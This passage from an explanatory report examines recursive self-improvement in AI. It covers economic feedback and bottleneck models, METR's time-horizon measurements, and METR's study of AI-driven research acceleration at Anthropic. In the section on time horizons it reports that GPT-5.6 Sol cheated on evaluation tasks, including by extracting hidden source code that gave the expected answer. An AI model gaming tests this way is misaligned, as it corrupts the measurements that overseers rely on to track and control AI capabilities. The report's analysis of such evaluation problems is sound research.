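Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that no past upheaval, including printing, the Black Death and nuclear weapons, was a true singularity, a break so complete that existing institutions could not cope. He proposes watching whether labor markets, schools and laws adapt to AI within years, which would suggest continuity, or whether AI overwhelms them within months. The weavers' case fits neither description, because British institutions were not overwhelmed within months, yet prosperity became widely shared only after about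 1850, more than forty years after the weavers' pay began to fall.

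## What economic models say about feedback and bottlenecks

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Unlike spinning machines, tractors and telephone exchanges, it could design its own successor, which would be better than it and could design a better one again. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The term now means a period in which AI progress becomes much faster because AI systems improve the systems that come after them, with less and less human help. People in the field call this process recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the process can run through a whole research operation that includes people, AI agents, automated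 tests and computers, so it doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because although better researchers make discoveries faster, the easiest discoveries come first, and the next machine may take far more work to build than the last.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours. He argued that human brains had stayed much the same while knowledge accumulated, whereas an AI could improve its own ability to make discoveries. Progress would then either die out or explode, because it would stay steady only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. Hanson replied that useful knowledge consists mostly of many small improvements, which firms copy and buy from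 one another. He expected the whole economy to speed up together and doubted that one project could outpace everyone else.

Current AI gives some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Several companies build systems of similar ability within months of one another, as Hanson would have expected. But one general method now works for language, code and images, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better. Neither had an estimate of how quickly returns diminish. Economists have since tried to measure this.

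### How the feedback works

The usual model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain innovation in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a version of it for AI. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software. If $A$ doubles, a laboratory needs half as much computing power to train a system of a given ability. The growth rate of $A$ is

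$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well extra researchers add up. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they repeat each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

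Suppose that AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research, and that research effort $R$ rises in proportion to software efficiency $A$. Replacing $R$ with $A$ gives a growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of $A$ then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1.

The table shows two such cases, and a third in which research effort stays fixed because AI does none of the research. In all three, the first doubling takes a year.

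| | AI does the research, λ = 1, β = 0.8 | AI does the research, λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 | Fixed research effort, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months | 20.9 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 2 years | 16 years |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 20 years | 344 years |

In the first case, the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into about 7.7 years. Something outside the equation must stop the process before then, as with Roodman's infinite economy. In the second case, the loop is too weak to cause an explosion and progress keeps slowing, but the software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in 20 years instead of 344.

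Yudkowsky was right that perfectly steady growth requires $\lambda$ to equal $\beta$ exactly. But when the two are nearly equal, both explosion and decline are slow at first. In the first column, progress takes a little under four years to become twice as fast as at the start. By then there have been as many doublings as five years at the original pace would have produced.

Progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as Roodman found for the whole economy and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes for AI. In the first case, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before but with twice the research effort, so it uses about 1.74 times as much work. In an analysis described in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This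 makes an explosion less likely, but the outcome depends on whether $\beta$ is larger than $\lambda$, not just on whether $\beta$ is above zero.

Most discussion concerns $\beta$, but a low $\lambda$ could also stop the loop. A million copies of one system may all try the same idea first, and some steps have to wait for earlier ones however many copies there are. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report for the research institute Epoch AI, in which Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after research is fully automated.

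### How strong the loop is now

Records of past progress can give the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ without separate values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$. If software has improved at a steady rate, growing research effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of ideas. In that case,

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

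Cunningham and his colleagues use an estimate that the efficiency of AI software has tripled each year. Staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of the two growth rates is about 1, which is the threshold between acceleration and decline.

Other estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organization, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, with a central estimate of 1.2. They guessed that an explosion driven by software alone had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Researchers at Epoch AI found a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. Nobody knows whether either is a good guide to language models, and every estimate comes from a time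 when people did nearly all the research.

AI does not yet do all the research, so we can't tell from the ratio alone whether the loop is strong enough today. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the ratio by how much software efficiency raises AI capability and by how much capability raises research effort. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1.

The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In the data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 1, doubling efficiency has to double research effort, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

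Cunningham and his colleagues then estimate how much each point has added to productivity so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% a point, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain itself.

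The comparison depends on a fourfold gain, which is probably too high because it comes from people judging their own work. The figure also covers only tasks that people do, and research needs computing time as well. Cunningham and his colleagues cite a survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. By the same calculation, these gains are only 2% to 4% a point, so the loop would have to be roughly four to seven times stronger. Naam similarly estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

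But the 15% threshold depends on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The next table changes only that estimate and keeps Cunningham and his colleagues' other inputs, including research effort that triples every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | λ/β | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
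| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers every stage of training. If it is right, even 9% a point would be enough for acceleration. The ratio would be lower if research effort has also been growing faster than threefold, which is likely now that laboratories use AI agents heavily.

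A second estimate of the same quantity gives more reason for doubt. Cunningham and his colleagues suggest multiplying the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by a measure of how far greater ability can replace additional copies. Studies from 2023 put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, laboratories would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No laboratory publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means that share was at most 1% at the start.

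In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose". They do not think the evidence for any particular obstacle is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also point out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from ordinary feedback to fully autonomous research. This explains some of the disagreement about whether it has begun. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, for example, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

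### When computing power for experiments runs short

AI researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, which takes a lot of computing power. The simple model leaves this out because it treats research as thinking alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold but the number of chips doesn't, most of the researchers may have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

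Economists describe such a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the whole, with a production function that has two inputs:

$$Y = \left[aX^{\rho} + (1-a)Z^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is output, and $X$ and $Z$ are the inputs, measured so that both start at 1. $X$'s initial share of total cost is $a$. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $X$ becomes 1% cheaper relative to $Z$, firms use about $\sigma$% more $X$ for each unit of $Z$.

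When $\sigma$ is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, so $X^{\rho}$ shrinks toward zero as $X$ grows. Even if $X$ becomes unlimited, output rises at most by the factor

$$(1-a)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Suppose researchers account for 30% of the cost of AI research and computing power for the rest. An older estimate put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, unlimited researchers with the same computers would produce 1.43 times as much research. Ten times as many researchers would produce 1.37 times as much, which is nearly all of the possible gain. After that, research effort barely rises as the software improves, while ideas keep getting harder to find, so the feedback loop weakens. If $\sigma$ is 0.9, the limit is about 25 times as much research, so progress could accelerate greatly before computing power held it back.

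Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the objection in this form and also more intuitively, as the claim that researchers with a fixed amount of computing power can improve their experiments only until they are running the best ones possible.

One reply is that better researchers can learn more from each experiment, for instance by testing ideas on small models, stopping failures early and thinking longer before using any chips. Another is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. In that case, the numbers of experiments and researchers both increase as $A$ rises, and the outcome again depends on whether $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

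The second reply works only if researchers can keep experimenting at a fixed size. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and if each generation of models needs larger experiments, efficiency gains go toward making experiments larger instead of running more of them. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted all computing power alike, it seemed easy to replace with researchers. When they accounted for experiments growing along with the best models, computing power and researchers were strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Both versions used the same companies and years, so the result depends on how experiments are defined.

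Other evidence suggests that software progress depends on model size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that it has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and his colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them, so without more chips, capability stops rising. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different methods.

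Progress in software can also be uneven. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each using half the computing power, and that AI eliminates the computing needed for the first. Training then needs half as much computing power, so software efficiency doubles, but it rises no further until somebody improves the second step. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs on the chips already uses half of their capacity, the best possible code can only double its speed. Cunningham and his colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. People inside a laboratory would find it hard to tell such a spurt from the beginning of an explosion.

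World capacity for AI computing has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to build factories and power stations, and it can't continue at the current rate for long. If spending on AI started at 0.5% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed world output in the fifth year. Falling chip prices would delay that point, but software would have to provide a growing share of progress as spending approached its limit.

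### Whether AI research will go the way of mathematics

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He used to think it was most of a decade away. He thinks AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and that automated research will then fit a great deal of progress into a single year. He also mentions that METR attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI.

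Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. In 2023 the best models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026, by his account, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without this ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand their results, while AI companies mostly want a method that makes training cheaper or models smarter and don't much care why it works.

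Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. According to his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the value of its central component, attention. A persistent AI system that knew all the neighboring fields might have combined the existing ideas sooner.

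The example makes it plausible that AI could find many useful improvements quickly. In the model, this supports a large rise in $R$ but is much weaker evidence about $\beta$. If AI first collects ideas that people had overlooked, those may run out, leaving harder ones. Cunningham and Manish Shetty have studied this possibility in what they call an apple-picking model. The two fields also differ in how much computing power it takes to test an idea. A formal proof needs little, but a new way of training large models may need a large training run, so the shortage of computing power could again limit progress.

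Eleven days later Patel answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One of them, who uses AI at work every day, said he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel largely agreed about the present. He said GPT-6 can solve a prize problem but can't edit his videos, and AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But GPT-6 is also better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he expects automated research to produce that much improvement in one year. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so this would be about six years of progress in one.

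Cindy Wu raised a harder objection. AI can improve a score very quickly, but somebody has to choose a score that measures what people want and that a system can't cheat. Patel proposed several:

- how well a model predicts text it has not seen
- how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
- whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity

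These are good measures of learning, and a model that did well on all of them would be impressive, but they are very different from most paid work. A manager, for example, has to judge whether a plan is wise, often years before anyone can know.

Wu also pointed out that researchers need data to train AI on whatever they decide to measure. Patel funded a study which found that better data explained more of the progress in basic training between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. He considers this good news for automation, because the data improved mainly when AI researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, and neither required experts in other subjects. But Cunningham and his colleagues suspect that filtering gives a gain only once. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* adds that artificial data works best where a computer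 can check the answers, as in mathematics and code. Further progress will probably require new methods that let AI learn from far fewer examples. If automated research found such a method, the data bottleneck would mostly disappear, so Patel's forecast depends heavily on whether AI can find one.

Cunningham and his colleagues allow for an outcome between Patel's forecast and his critics' more skeptical view. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve AI software. Progress in these could accelerate while the broad abilities that most businesses pay for improve at the usual pace. The narrow abilities could also lead to a discovery that improves the rest.

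### From more thinking to more output

Even superhuman AI in every field would not automatically produce a much larger economy. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses would still need beds and nurses, and a builder with perfect plans would still need concrete. The bottleneck formula applies here too, with cognitive work as the first input and everything else as the second. The table shows how many times larger output could be if part of the economy's inputs became unlimited.

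| Share that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 25 |
| 60% | 1.36 | 2.5 | 39 | 3,800 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 billion |

If $\sigma$ is 1 or more, there is no upper limit. The very large numbers in the table are out of reach in practice, because output would approach them only with absurd amounts of the abundant input. But the table shows why economists who agree about what AI can do still disagree about growth. For the same 60% of inputs, changing $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the maximum gain from two and a half times to almost forty times.

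Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, producing anything takes many tasks that can't easily replace one another. As machines take over some of them, those tasks become cheap and make up a smaller part of total spending, so growth comes to depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". Similarly, farming in rich countries produces far more food than it did two centuries ago but accounts for only a few percent of income. But Aghion and his colleagues also show that growth can become explosive if machines can do every task, including research.

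Charles Jones now describes the remaining human tasks as weak links because they limit total output. Computing supports his view, as calculation has become many millions of times cheaper since the 1950s and American growth has not accelerated. In a model he built with Christopher Tonetti, automation does speed up growth, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise be, and only 19% higher in 2060. Jones and Tonetti base their model on how automation has progressed in the past, though, so like the rest of the historical record, it will understate how quickly the gains come if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

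The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is more skeptical still in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He uses a standard result: a small saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share. He takes an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and another that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23% of these. That leaves 4.6% of the economy. Experiments with early chatbots suggested average savings of about 14% of total costs, so

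$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066.$$

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade. He lowers this to 0.53% because he expects the later tasks to be harder for AI. Per year, this is about a quarter of Crafts's estimate of what railways added to British labor productivity at their peak, although the two measures differ somewhat.

Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, and his estimate of the economic effect is reasonable if AI hardly improves on early chatbots. But all three inputs describe the AI of 2023 and how quickly firms could profitably use it. If AI affected half of all tasks, and firms used it for all of them and saved half the cost, the same formula would give 25%, though the formula is meant for small savings and would be less accurate for a change that large. More importantly, Acemoglu leaves out any effect of AI on research, so his estimate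 can't show whether the feedback loop will work.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that growth could be much faster if AI could replace human labor broadly, in physical work as well as in offices. In today's economy, investors can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine eventually adds less. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, this limit would disappear. Suppose that a machine costs \$50,000, produces \$50,000 of goods a year and never wears out, and that its owner spends 40% of the proceeds on more machines. The number of machines then grows by 40% a year without any new inventions. If some machines did research, growth would speed up further, as in Kremer's model.

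Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and don't think most of them are likely to be decisive. They still conclude only that such growth is plausible, and that high confidence in it is unjustified. Erdil distinguishes such growth from a sudden explosion in software. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion making AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

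The disagreement between the weak-link economists and Erdil and Besiroglu is therefore partly about $\sigma$ and partly about $a$. Many estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are below 1, which supports the weak-link view. But they come from periods when machines could do only some of what people do. Substitution is also usually easier over longer periods, once firms have had time to reorganize, as factories did around electric motors. The automated share, $a$, can also grow. At a $\sigma$ of 0.5, raising it from 30% to 90% raises the limit from 1.43 to 10, and at 100% the limit disappears. The forecast then depends on how long people keep doing the last tasks, including those that law or customers reserve for them.

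Spending is one way to tell which is happening. If AI stays confined to a fixed set of tasks and $\sigma$ is below 1, its share of total spending should fall as it becomes abundant. In the example with an initial share of 30% and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, a tenfold increase in AI would cut its share to about 4%, and most of the income would go to the people and things that are still scarce. So far, AI's share has grown instead. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, by the estimates Cunningham and his colleagues use, while the price of a given ability has fallen steeply. This could mean that AI replaces other inputs easily, or that it started from a very small base and keeps taking over new tasks. Spending on tasks that AI took over several years ago could separate these two explanations, which total revenue can't do.

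## Tests of AI systems and measurements inside laboratories

The strength of the feedback loop in AI research depends on how fast AI systems are improving and how much of that improvement comes from AI's own work. Outside groups can estimate the speed of improvement by testing publicly available systems. AI's contribution is much harder to measure because the research happens inside a few companies. Those companies supplied nearly all the figures on it until November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic.

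### The length of task AI can finish

Most tests of AI go out of date quickly. Once systems get nearly everything right, researchers have to write a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem in 2025 by rating every task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging in difficulty from single steps in software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

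An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $k$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That length is the time a person needs, not the time the AI takes.

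Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, as they stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

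The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a $k$ of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would complete a third of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week and 95% of those that take five minutes. It would reach 99% success only on tasks of 20 seconds or less. How impressive a single horizon sounds therefore depends on the success rate. Opus 4.6 doubled GPT-5.2's horizon at 50% but hardly improved on it at 80%.

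METR updated its measurements on November 20 with results from a new set of tasks, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal, who relies on a report by The Information, gives the doubling time as 3.6 months.

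Earlier estimates of growth were lower, partly because the tasks were different. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models themselves had not changed, but the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

The next table shows how much the choice of doubling time matters. The last column shows when a horizon that starts at 40 hours would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

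| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from a week to a year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 165 days | 4.6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.0 years |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1.7 years |

The fastest and slowest estimates differ by less than a year. That difference matters far less than whether the trend continues and whether an hour of test tasks is equivalent to an hour of ordinary work.

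The longest horizons are also the least reliable. To estimate the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the system fails, and very few tasks are long enough for that, so the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 60. Timing long tasks is also expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each one.

Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success makes the horizon too long, but counting it as a failure may make it too short, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. METR concluded that the result depended heavily on this choice.

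Even an accurate horizon applies only to tasks like those in the test, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original study no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but the new results show a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

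AI models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". But Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish, because people have to judge every result and may disagree.

### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale used to estimate the strength of the feedback loop, covers more subjects. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each system together, so it can compare systems that never took the same test. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Both figures appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article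 from the Russian technology site iXBT on OpenAI's use of AI in research.

A point on this scale has no obvious meaning, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that, among the models METR has tested, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's 131 days almost exactly. The conversion comes from METR's own measurements, and both measures rely mostly on questions with definite answers, which limits how much the match shows.

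Problems in the underlying tests also affect any index built from them. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI had designed around the model and 62.7% with a neutral set-up, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both scores are valid, but only the second allows a fair comparison between companies. A customer who can build good software around a model may get results closer to the first.

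### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public tests can show that AI is improving faster without showing why. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to try to find out. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work on the estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models for the analysis.

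METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR also reported several other figures, which measure different things.

| Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's test scores since October 2025, compared with its earlier growth |
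| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same estimate under other choices of data and method |
| 1.4 times | The estimate when METR includes models from all developers |
| About 2 times (possibly 1.3 or 3) | METR's overall judgment of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks |

Press accounts have quoted both uncertainty ranges for the headline estimate. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gives 1.5 to 2.8 as the statistical interval for the benchmark trend. The looser range, 1.3 to 3, describes how far off METR thinks its overall conclusion could be.

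Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher number because it included models Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Public models alone therefore could not have shown the full acceleration.

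The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations, and METR does not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the gain was catching up with other companies. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case comparing it with them would understate its progress. Naam thinks much of the public acceleration was catching up.

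Toby Ord offers a different reason for doubt, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls the strongest objection she has seen. Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-time gain. After allowing for this, Ord also gets 1.4, though by a different method from METR's. Some of Anthropic's own figures fit his reading. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, putting it about five months ahead, but Claude Opus 4.7 came within about a point of that trend.

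Mowshowitz argues that a single jump at Mythos no longer explains the pattern once the unreleased models are on the chart. METR is also confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. That doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute could have grown at its usual average rate and still arrived in one large step. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced that it was right.

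### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI now causes most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would have raised the pace from 1.2 to 2, or by about two-thirds.

Employees report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Even if the estimates were accurate, the overall gain could be much smaller, because experiments still need computing time.

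The interviews suggest that AI helps mostly as an assistant. METR reports that AI working entirely on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". One employee told METR that people had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. In this example people still supply the ideas, but they can test many more of them.

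The timing partly supports METR's guess. Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, so the timing doesn't establish how much AI contributed at the start. According to Naam, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much of it AI caused.

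METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Several forecasters have nevertheless shortened their timelines since the study appeared.

### Evidence the public can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR could say that its conclusions depended on this material, but it acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

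The redactions make it hard to settle the argument over test scores. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part it could publish. METR also says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Its view carries some weight because it saw data that its critics have not, but outsiders cannot tell whether Ord's objection applies to that evidence too. People who saw the evidence disagreed about what it meant. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project came to believe that progress had roughly doubled.

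METR depends on donations and does not accept payment from AI companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But it relies on those companies for access, and it notes that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

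Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This is a reasonable concern for anyone who thinks faster progress is dangerous, but it also means the public is less likely to see strong evidence about the cause of the speed-up than weak evidence.

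The public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave less detail than the private one about how much AI had sped up the company's progress. The public version put the speedup at less than a factor of 2, the threshold at which Anthropic had promised to take stronger precautions. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

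McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. The company partly addressed this in its stock market filing. Rodriguez reports that in the latest version, Anthropic says it has now crossed its threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

### What the laboratories measure themselves

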